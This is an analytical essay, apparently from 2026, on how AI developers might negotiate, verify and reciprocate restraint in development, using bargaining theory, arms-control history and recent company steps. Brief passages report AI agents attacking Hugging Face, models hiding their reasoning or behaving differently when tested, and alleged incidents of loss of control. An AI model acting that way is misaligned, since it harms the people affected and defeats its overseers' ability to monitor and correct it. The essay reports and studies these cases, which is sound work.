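No comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google has appeared, so Anthropic has to guess about them too. On 22 November, OpenAI published figures that Altman described as "a lot of transparency into our pretraining progress", in a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Pretraining is only the first stage of training. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, credits OpenAI and Google with releasing more detailed data than Anthropic on how their own staff use AI. He argues from these data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than its test scores suggest. If he is right, a rival could overrate Anthropic by judging it on Model 4's score.

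Anonymous employees describe a larger gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays their view that both companies' unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. Seven weeks of progress seems too little to count as "far more", but the sources may have had newer models in mind, or abilities that the index measures poorly.

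### Why each side misstates its strength

Powell traced some wars to promises that a rising state cannot bind itself to keep. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon had also pointed to private information as a cause of war. Each state knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has reasons to misstate them.

The payoff table can show how this blocks a deal. Joint restraint is worth 6 to developers A and B together. If A has no hidden lead, a race gives each of them 1. If A has a much stronger unreleased model, a race gives A 3 and B nothing. B must make A a single offer without knowing whether A has that lead. B can offer 3 and keep 3, and A will accept in either case. Or B can offer 1 and keep 5, but A will accept only if it has no hidden lead.

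If B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A has a hidden lead, the low offer gives B an average of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, more than the certain 3 from the safe offer. B therefore makes the low offer, and three times in ten A is strong, refuses and races, so they share 3 instead of 6. B would make the safe offer only if it thought the chance was above 40 per cent.

A could tell B that it has a lead. But an A without one would want to make the same claim, because it would get 3 instead of 1 if B believed it, so B has no reason to believe the claim. If a lead could be proved, an A that had one would gladly prove it, and B could then take a refusal as a sign that A had none.

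That inference fails if the proof itself is valuable to B. Fearon noted that states sometimes hide their strength because revealing it would leave them militarily vulnerable. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, made a similar argument when he defended the cuts to METR's report, partly on the grounds that the full version "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A developer with a real lead may refuse to prove it for this reason, and a developer without one can give the same excuse.

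A developer has reasons both to overstate and to understate its strength, because its public claims reach different audiences. Investors and rivals may offer it better terms if it looks strong, while regulators may leave it alone if it looks weak.

### A standoff in which nobody learns anything

In standard bargaining models, talks gradually reveal how strong a party is, because a weak party is quicker to accept a poor offer. Each refusal makes the other side more confident that it faces a strong party, so it raises its offer until they agree. *A Theory of Bargaining Deadlock* (Hwang, 2013) shows how this learning can stop.

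In his example, an entrepreneur is selling a company to an investment fund. The seller knows how good the company is, but the fund does not. The fund makes an offer in each round. If the seller refuses, a competing buyer may make a bid, which is higher if the company is good. The fund cannot see whether this has happened.

Each refusal of the fund's offer suggests that the company is good, because the owner of a good company can hope for more. But such an owner would also have left as soon as a competitor's bid came in, so the seller's staying suggests a poor company. When outside bids matter enough, the two inferences can cancel exactly.

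In an example with 100 sellers, 40 own good companies and 60 own poor ones, and each has a 10 per cent chance of receiving an outside bid in a given round. Four owners of good companies receive a bid and leave. Owners of poor companies stay even when they receive a bid, but in equilibrium six of them (10 per cent) accept the fund's low offer. That leaves 36 good companies and 54 poor ones. The share of good ones is still 40 per cent, so the fund has learned nothing and will behave the same way in the next round. When rounds are frequent, it makes the same low offer in nearly every one.

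The standoff can end in three ways:

- The fund makes a high offer that any seller would accept.
- The owner of a poor company takes the low offer.
- The owner of a good company leaves for an outside bid.

The fund and the owner of a poor company are each indifferent between giving way and holding out, and both choose at random. The standoff may therefore end suddenly without a trigger, even though neither side has learned anything or softened, or it may last beyond any given date. Verification would remove the deadlock, because a fund that knew how good the company was would offer the least this seller would take, and the seller would accept at once.

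Among AI developers, the seller would be a company that knows how good its unreleased model is. The outside bid might be a large contract that requires developing at full speed and is worth more to a company with a better model. A company that kept refusing a pacing deal would look strong unless it also failed to pull ahead. In that case it would look weak, and its rivals could keep offering the same inadequate terms.

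Hwang's model fits AI developers only loosely. A developer does not have to wait for a chance to race, and Hwang cites models in which an alternative that is always available removes the delay altogether, because the parties either settle or walk away at the start. Also, no company is known to have repeated an offer on pacing that another kept refusing. The model is more useful as a warning that if talks in the planned standards body dragged on, outsiders could infer little from that alone about who was ahead.

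### Imitating a party that never gives in

A company may also hide how much it would concede. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul study this in "Bargaining and Reputation" (2000). In their model, there is a small chance that a party is stubborn and will never accept less than it has demanded. A flexible party would settle for less, but it can imitate a stubborn one and hope that its opponent gives in first. By holding out, it gains a *reputation for stubbornness*, others' belief that it is stubborn.

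Let two developers each demand 0.6 of the surplus. Each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is stubborn, and each discounts the future at a rate of 0.1 a month. A developer that gives in gets 0.4. If its rival gives in instead, it gets 0.6, which is 0.2 more. Waiting costs it 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a month. It is therefore willing either to wait or to give in only if the chance that its rival will give in is

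0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2 a month.

If a rival's chance of conceding were higher, no flexible developer would give in, and if it were lower, flexible developers would give in immediately. In equilibrium, each developer therefore expects its rival to concede at random, at a rate of 0.2 a month. Only flexible developers concede, so the longer a developer holds out, the more likely it seems to be stubborn.

| Months since the demands | Chance that a developer still holding out is stubborn | Chance that the standoff is still going on |
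|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 18% | 30% |
| 6 | 33% | 9% |
| 9 | 60% | 3% |
| 11.5 | 100% | 1% |

A flexible developer holds out for at most ln(10)/0.2 = 11.5 months. If nobody has conceded by then, both are stubborn and will never agree. Half of all standoffs end within about eight weeks, but the delay still leaves a flexible developer with less than the 0.5 it would have got from an even split. Because it is willing to concede on the first day, it can expect no more than the 0.4 it would get by doing so.

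If both developers were more patient, discounting the future at a tenth of that rate, the standoff could last 115 months and each would still expect 0.4. A stronger reputation for stubbornness would help the developer that had it. If B thought there was a 20 per cent chance that A was stubborn, while A still put B's chance at 10 per cent, a flexible B would have more reason to concede early, and in equilibrium B would concede at the outset half the time. A would then expect 0.5 and B would still expect 0.4, so each developer has a reason to appear stubborn.

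These numbers depend on the demands of 0.6. In the full model, flexible parties choose which type of stubborn party to imitate. Abreu and Gul find that the delay approaches zero as stubborn parties become rare, provided there are enough different demands to imitate.

Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Steven Lehrer tested the model in a laboratory experiment, reported in "Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types" (2015). Participants might face a computer that always demanded the same share, and the researchers varied that share and the chance of facing the computer. Many participants copied the computer's demand, as the theory predicts. Because the researchers added the stubborn players themselves, the experiment does not show how common such players are among chief executives. Amodei and Altman, at least, did not behave like stubborn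 players over their November proposals.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model competing AI teams and find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. So even if ignorance blocks deals, it may not follow that developers should know more about one another.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found a more mixed result in "Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races" (2024). In their model, competitors can give up some safety to perform better in the race, and a disaster harms everyone. They compare three situations: nobody knows anyone's capability, each competitor knows only its own, and everyone knows everyone's.

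Openness has two opposite effects in this model, and either can be the larger. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead can be careful without much risk of losing. If they learn that they are close, they reduce safety, since a small reduction could decide the race. Races in the model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

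The leading AI companies seem close in capability. Amodei puts the American ones a few months apart, and seven weeks of Anthropic's progress separate its best public model from Model 4. If OpenAI or Google learned that they were only that far behind, they might well try harder to catch up. But the companies in this theoretical model have no way to agree on limits, so the danger it shows is from disclosure without a deal. Parties to a deal mainly need to know whether the others are keeping to it, and they can sometimes check this without learning how strong the others are.

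### What developers can check about each other

A *verifiable commitment* is a promise whose breach a rival or a third party would have a useful chance of detecting. Whether AI developers can make one depends on what they promise.

| What to check | Method | What it would miss | How ready it was by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing use** | Satellite images, power records, checks on where chips are | What the chips are doing; better algorithms | Outsiders make rough estimates; secure reporting by chips needs more work |
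| **Training runs** | Comparing saved snapshots of a model with the declared training | Training on chips outside the scheme | Research, not routine practice |
| **Test results** | Outsiders run agreed tests | Models that act differently under test; models nobody submits | In use, mostly by invitation |
| **Security practice** | Audits and staged break-ins | Undiscovered flaws; lapses after the audit | Routine for ordinary business threats, immature against hostile states |

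Computing use is the easiest of these to observe from outside, because large data centres need a lot of land and electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimates data centres' capacity from satellite images and public permits. "Verification methods for international AI agreements" (Wasil et al., 2024) also discusses customs data, whistleblowers and inspections of chip factories. In late 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia built optional software that can help show which country a chip is in.

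But rivals counting chips would have missed Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and 新智元 reports that compute growth slowed after October 2025. Most of the speed-up came from using AI to do research. One of the two pacing laws Amodei has described is a cap on computing power. Rivals could partly check whether companies complied, but the cap would leave progress from using AI to do research largely unrestricted.

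Checking a training run requires records from inside the developer. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023). Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full record of the run. An inspector could later pick two snapshots of the model and check that training with the declared data and code produces the later one from the earlier one. A developer could still train a second model on chips the inspector did not know about, so the method also needs a reliable count of chips.

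In "Verifying International Agreements on AI" (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues examine how such checks might work between states. They describe six largely independent approaches, which use security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people, including whistleblowers. They conclude that these approaches could eventually work, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat.

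Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would be harder to verify than a training run, because an inspector would have to establish what a finished model was being used for. Staff might use the same model to fix a payroll program and to improve the code for its successor. An inspector could distinguish these uses from logs of staff use, but the logs would also show much of what the company was researching.

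In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's public models for dangerous tendencies. The exercise showed that competitors can do this without a treaty or a regulator, but it left out unreleased models. Even if rivals tested those too, a good result might show only that a model behaved well while being watched, because some advanced systems reportedly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it, according to Business Today. Secure hardware can certify that a given model earned a given score without revealing the model, but it can't certify that the company has no stronger one.

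RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" (2024) defines five security levels that auditors can use as a common standard. An audit could confirm that a company limits who can copy a model, or that hired attackers failed to steal it, but it could not prove that a better attacker would fail. Security matters to rivals because a company that holds back gains little if thieves can take its model and pass it to someone who won't hold back.

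### Inspection that gives away secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) why states often keep arming when an agreement would be cheaper for both. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see can help an enemy attack, so there may be no level of inspection that both sides accept. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when its government had to admit weapons inspectors while fearing attack by the countries that backed the inspections.

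Each developer in the payoff table gains 2 from joint restraint. If an inspection strong enough to deter cheating also exposed secrets worth 2.5 to the inspected company, that company would rather race. A lighter inspection might reduce its payoff by only 0.5 but leave its rival unable to trust the deal. Two equally advanced companies could partly make up their losses by learning from each other. A leader would lose more than it learned, so it should be the most reluctant to let inspectors in.

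Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show the same trade-off on a small scale. McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and gives two reasons for them: commercial sensitivity and the danger of speeding up other developers. Either reason could justify the same cuts, so an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered. The danger is still real, and rivals could learn even from the public version that using AI for research had brought large gains.

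One remedy is to let a trusted outsider see a developer's secrets and publish only conclusions. METR did roughly this, and evaluators with permanent access could do it more thoroughly. But METR says the public must now rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and a rival may want better assurance before it gives up a lead. thezvi endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could put the full evidence before people who do not build AI. More modestly, California law already requires large developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and it exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

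Another approach is to build devices that reveal only the answer to an agreed question. Researchers in nuclear arms control have developed equipment that measures a warhead and displays only whether it matches the declared type. For AI, secure chips or cryptographic proofs might confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the data or the method. Both sides would have to trust the device, and the developer's engineers would know its weaknesses better than any visiting inspector. It also could not detect a useful idea that a researcher had not yet put into code.

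Developers could also postpone disclosure. A company would deposit a digital fingerprint of its records today and open the records only if a dispute arose or once the methods in them were out of date. If it altered the records in the meantime, the fingerprint would no longer match. Because the field moves fast, secrets may lose much of their value within months, but a company that cheated would already have gained a head start by the time rivals discovered the breach.

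A different rule would shrink the gap itself. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. He offers this as an amendment to Amodei's waiting period and expects it to help researchers improve safety methods. The rule would also let rivals test the model themselves without seeing how its developer made it.

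The drawback is that some of these models may be too dangerous to release, as the employees who spoke to Mills fear. A company with such a model would have to either expose the public to it or give up using it for research, and giving it up would be real restraint. But rivals would still need a way to tell whether a company was secretly using an unreleased model to build the next one.

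## Unilateral first steps: embedded evaluators and a delayed training run

Developers that cannot see inside one another's laboratories are unlikely to settle everything in one deal. Between August and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took several smaller steps, each without waiting for a signed agreement. Some were offers that a rival could match, and others were more like repairs after an accident. The theory of partial offers explains why small concessions can build up to a large agreement and why they can also stop early.

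### Evaluators, pauses and a delay

In its post "Path to Astra", OpenAI says it halted one kind of training for two weeks in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in the same period. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". In September OpenAI paused again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models.

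On 12 September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. He wanted governments to require the same of rivals, but Anthropic's promise did not depend on that. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised within a day to match it. Companies that make such public promises on their own also need no antitrust waiver or exemption. For safety talks between competitors, Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver, and Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

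On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successors.

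| Step | Cost to the company | Who can check it | How reversible it is | Matched by rivals? | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's evaluators** | Staff time; risk of leaks and bad publicity | METR, within its access | Anthropic could end the access, but not recall what METR had learned | By OpenAI, in part | METR's team had access by 15 October |
| **OpenAI's evaluators** | The same, with tighter limits | Four assessors, each on its own topic | The first projects are short | This was itself a match | Agreements announced on 16 November |
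| **OpenAI's pauses** | Lost training time, of unknown value | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI decides when to resume | Anthropic paused some training in August | Carried out, by OpenAI's account |
| **Anthropic's delay** | At least six weeks on one model's pretraining | Possibly METR's team | Anthropic can start at any time | No known match | Under way |
| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | Two weeks' research use of each new model | Possibly METR's team | Anthropic can drop it | No known match | Planned as a trial |

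The Indian Express reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported Amodei's September call to slow down. Neither is known to have since delayed a training run or embedded evaluators on Anthropic's terms.

### How OpenAI's match differs from Anthropic's offer

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. The evaluators have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

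Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. To reduce that risk, METR keeps the team's work from its other staff, even those who deal with Anthropic on other projects. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

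Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks a cut was justified. These terms resulted from bargaining. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open late in the talks. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

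OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. But each has a limited assignment. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study a single large training run, less than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

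Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work (quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

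OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its announcement linked the programme to the White House accord, which calls for independent assessments, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat from that pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors still had to negotiate for small improvements in access. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their criticism, since "employee-like" does not fit well for an assessor who needs permission to talk to most employees.

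Anthropic's terms also fall short of full employee access, though by less, as thezvi points out. How much they add to earlier practice is still uncertain. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the company's monitoring systems. McCandlish has said publicly that METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it (ETV Bharat). None of the publications METR had listed by November is identified as the embedded team's work. So far the terms have added the right to stay and to publish, but METR has not yet shown publicly how it will use that right.

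### Cutting restraint into steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood recommended small unilateral concessions as a way out of the nuclear arms race in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called the method graduated reciprocation. One side announces a concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other has promised anything, and invites a response. The concession should be easy to check, and the side making it should still be able to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger.

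In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The Soviet Union made conciliatory gestures in return, and by August the two countries and Britain had signed a partial test ban. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated this as a trial of the gradual approach in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967). But the governments had discussed a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both superpowers, so the effect of Kennedy's announcement is hard to isolate.

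Anthropic's evaluator pledge closely follows Osgood's method. The company announced the pledge without waiting for rivals and had METR's team in place within five weeks. OpenAI then responded with a smaller step, which Osgood's method allows.

The payoff table shows why steps can help. Each developer gets 3 if both restrain, 4 if it races alone, 0 if it restrains alone and 1 if both race. If they settle the whole matter at once, a company gains 1 by racing, and its rival has nothing left to withhold in response. Suppose instead that they divide the restraint into ten equal steps, each worth a tenth as much, and check what the other did before starting the next one. A company that cheats at one step gets 0.4 instead of 0.3, a gain of 0.1. If its rival races from then on, the cheater gets 0.1 instead of 0.3 at every later step, losing 0.2 each time.

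| Step | Gain from cheating now | Loss over the later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 |

If both companies know that the tenth step is the last, both will race there whatever happened before. Good behaviour at the ninth step therefore brings no reward, and both race there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth step and to each one before it, so two companies that follow it through never start cooperating, even though cheating seems worthwhile only at the tenth step.

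The scheme can survive if nobody knows which step will be the last. Let *p* be the chance that another step follows the current one. The expected number of further steps is *p*/(1 − *p*), and a cheat loses 0.2 on each, so restraint holds if

0.2 × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.1,

which requires *p* to be at least one third. Shrinking steps also work, because they need not have an end. If each step covers half of what remains, a step that covers a share *x* offers a gain of *x* from cheating, but all the later steps together are worth 2*x*, ignoring any cost of waiting. In practice companies cannot go on halving a delay, since a rival would hardly notice a few hours.

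Anthropic has left the end of its delay open, but this does not meet the condition, because any extension depends on Anthropic's own progress on safety. The delay would be the same length whether a rival delayed its own training or raced, so the open end gives other companies no reason to join in.

### Why the steps may stay small or stop early

In "Joint Projects without Commitment" (1991), Anat Admati and Motty Perry study two partners who take turns paying for a project that is worth nothing until it is complete. Neither partner can recover what it has paid, so one that paid a large amount early would have little left to withhold if the other stopped contributing. The partners therefore pay in instalments and may fail to complete a project worth more than it costs. An industry-wide inspection system resembles such a project because it gives much less assurance while one leading developer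 stays outside it.

In "Gradualism and Irreversibility" (2002), Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas consider cooperation that can increase but never decrease. If one side stops increasing its cooperation, the other can punish it only by refusing to do more, because neither side can withdraw what it has already done. Each step therefore has to be small compared with the gains still to come.

Lockwood and Thomas also find that, when payoffs change smoothly, cooperation stops short of the best level however patient the parties are. Near that level, another step by both sides brings almost no benefit, but a party still gains noticeably by skipping its own step. This problem does not arise in the ten-step example because every step is worth the same, but real safety measures probably have diminishing returns. A sixth month of extra testing may find far fewer faults than the first, yet it delays the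 company just as long.

The steps taken in 2026 are only partly irreversible. Anthropic cannot recover the weeks it has lost or take back the information METR has seen, but it can start training tomorrow, and OpenAI can decline to renew its assessors' contracts. Being able to withdraw lets a company respond more strongly to a rival that cheats, but it also makes the company's promise less reassuring to rivals that don't cheat.

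Large concessions carry another risk, which Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel analyse in "Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games" (2004). Either party can end the talks, and what each then gets depends on what the other has already conceded. Suppose that A and B each demand 3 from a surplus of 4, and that an arbitrator will split the difference if either asks. At first the arbitrator would give each side 2. If A lowers its demand to 2.4, leaving 1.6 for B, the arbitrator would give B 2.3, the midpoint of 1.6 and 3. B's fallback has risen by 0.3 without B conceding anything. After a large concession by A, B might do better to call the arbitrator at once than to keep talking, so each side concedes a little and waits.

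For AI developers, the arbitrator might be a government that bases a rule on a company's voluntary practice. Amodei notes that the White House accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic probably welcomes that, because the accord extends the burden to its rivals. A unilateral delay, however, gives OpenAI and Google six weeks to gain on Anthropic. This improves what they would get without a deal and weakens Anthropic's position unless the delay persuades one of them to hold back.

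### How large a gesture has to be

In "Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation" (2000), Andrew Kydd examines how much a party must give up for a gesture to be persuasive. In his model, trustworthy parties prefer to cooperate if the other side does, while untrustworthy parties would take advantage of that cooperation. A gesture reassures only if trustworthy parties are willing to make it and untrustworthy ones are not.

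In a version that uses the payoff table, an untrustworthy company gets 4 from racing alone. A trustworthy one gets only 2, perhaps because its staff would object, so it prefers joint restraint, which gives it 3. Each company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy. Both choose restraint or racing on one part of the issue, see the result, and then choose again on the rest. If either races on the first part, both race on the rest. The table shows a company's expected payoff if its rival takes early restraint as proof of trustworthiness.

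| Share covered by the first step | Untrustworthy: restrains first, then races | Untrustworthy: races throughout | Trustworthy: restrains first | Trustworthy: races throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 70% | 1.20 | 1.63 | 1.11 | 1.21 |

When the first step covers 10 per cent of the matter, an untrustworthy company does much better by imitating a trustworthy one, so restraint is no evidence of trustworthiness. At 50 per cent, an untrustworthy company prefers to race immediately, while a trustworthy one still restrains itself. At 70 per cent, even a trustworthy company finds the risk too great. With these numbers, the first step has to cover between about 47 and 60 per cent for restraint to distinguish the two. If each company initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the other was trustworthy, imitation would be more tempting,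 and the step would have to cover at least 60 per cent.

This is a problem for Osgood's advice to begin small. A small step may start an exchange between parties that already trust each other a little, but it does not show who is trustworthy. Kydd applied his theory to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made large concessions. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same.

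Anthropic's six-week delay looks small by this standard. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability, and six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of that. The comparison is rough because the payoffs in the example are invented, but a company that merely wanted its rivals to slow down could probably accept a delay of this length.

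### Were these really concessions?

Critics can argue that the delay sets Anthropic back little. METR measured a pace of progress about 1.9 times the earlier one, so a year at that pace would still bring about 1.7 times as much progress as before, even if all progress stopped for six weeks. And progress need not stop, because Anthropic has delayed only the pretraining of one model and can keep working on its existing models. Amodei answers, as WPXI reports, that leads in this industry are short, with even Chinese models usually trailing American ones by no more than a year. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at some near-term sacrifice, but adds that at other times it does not.

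The size of the sacrifice is harder to judge now that Anthropic has public shareholders. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though other news may have contributed and he could not have counted on the rise. The announcement came 11 days after the company's stock market debut, so it cannot have helped raise the $81 billion Anthropic collected there, though the September pledge may have. If investors reward restraint, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy company would want the reward too. Such a reward would also support Sacks's claim that slowing down is good business.

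One objection to OpenAI's steps is that events forced them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that the companies disclosed between July and September. OpenAI's pauses followed such incidents, and it announced its assessors at about the time California sued it, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company that stops to repair a dangerous system may be acting responsibly, but its rivals learn little about whether it would hold back when nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI emphasises that its September pause set it back against competitors. It may well have done so, but rivals would not take a pause forced by an incident as an offer to them.

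Amodei says that no specific incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but the company's own policy may still have put pressure on it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic had set a threshold for the point where help from AI doubles its pace, so that twelve months bring what once took twenty-four. Anthropic planned that its models would be harder to steal by then and that it would be monitoring all its internal AI development. After METR's November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already (quoted by thezvi).

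If Cotra is right, Anthropic may be using part of the delay for security work that its policy already required. The delay would then be evidence that Anthropic kept a promise, which is a different kind of evidence but still valuable because the company has amended its promises before. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its compliance with the policy. That analysis could show how much of the work was already due.

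January will be a harder test. If a rival has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic's safety work is unfinished, extending the delay would mean a loss that a rising share price might not offset. METR's team could tell the public whether Anthropic had waited.

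## Promises that take effect only if others join

A company that fears falling behind can make a *conditional commitment*, a promise that binds only if named others make or keep a matching one. Anthropic's next training run, by contrast, will start at the same time whether or not a rival agrees to wait. The escape clauses in the companies' safety policies also depend on rivals, but they mainly release a company from restraint when others race, whereas a conditional commitment would produce restraint once enough others agreed to it.

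Two well-known texts come close to a promise that takes effect only if others join. OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to help a rival in certain circumstances, and "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 2026, asks for the means to slow down together.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that leaves too little time for safety. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

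The other project does not have to slow down or promise anything in return. The idea is that a leader with nobody close behind can take its time over safety and still finish first. With five developers near the front, the leader would have that time only if all four rivals dropped out.

OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions hold. It would have to conclude that a rival had good values and was ahead, although it cannot see the rival's unreleased models. When the leading companies are only months apart, each can easily believe it will reach AGI first. If Anthropic and Google both looked close, the clause would not determine which of them OpenAI should help. An agreement by one large AI company to stop competing with another would also risk an antitrust case.

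### Whether the clause still stands

The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and it has some legal backing. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which its nonprofit controls. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company must publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general secured a similar condition. Disputes over the California agreement go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it alone.

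OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice only of certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control. The mission is in the company's certificate of incorporation, which the memorandum calls its "Delaware charter". The notice requirement does not mention the OpenAI Charter. A rival counting on OpenAI's help is not a party to the agreement and probably could not enforce it.

OpenAI's more recent statements depart from the Charter's promise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat it, as Euronews (2026) noticed. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which sounds more like a joint pause than like helping a winner. In November OpenAI wrote that it wants an industry in which many companies succeed, not a race with a "sole winner", whereas the Charter clause makes most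 sense if one project is going to win.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, asked the company in September to confirm in its first annual report that it still holds to the promise and to describe its preparations. It also pointed to a rule that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The rule would make it easier for directors to approve very expensive assistance under the clause, but OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

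### What the July letter asks for

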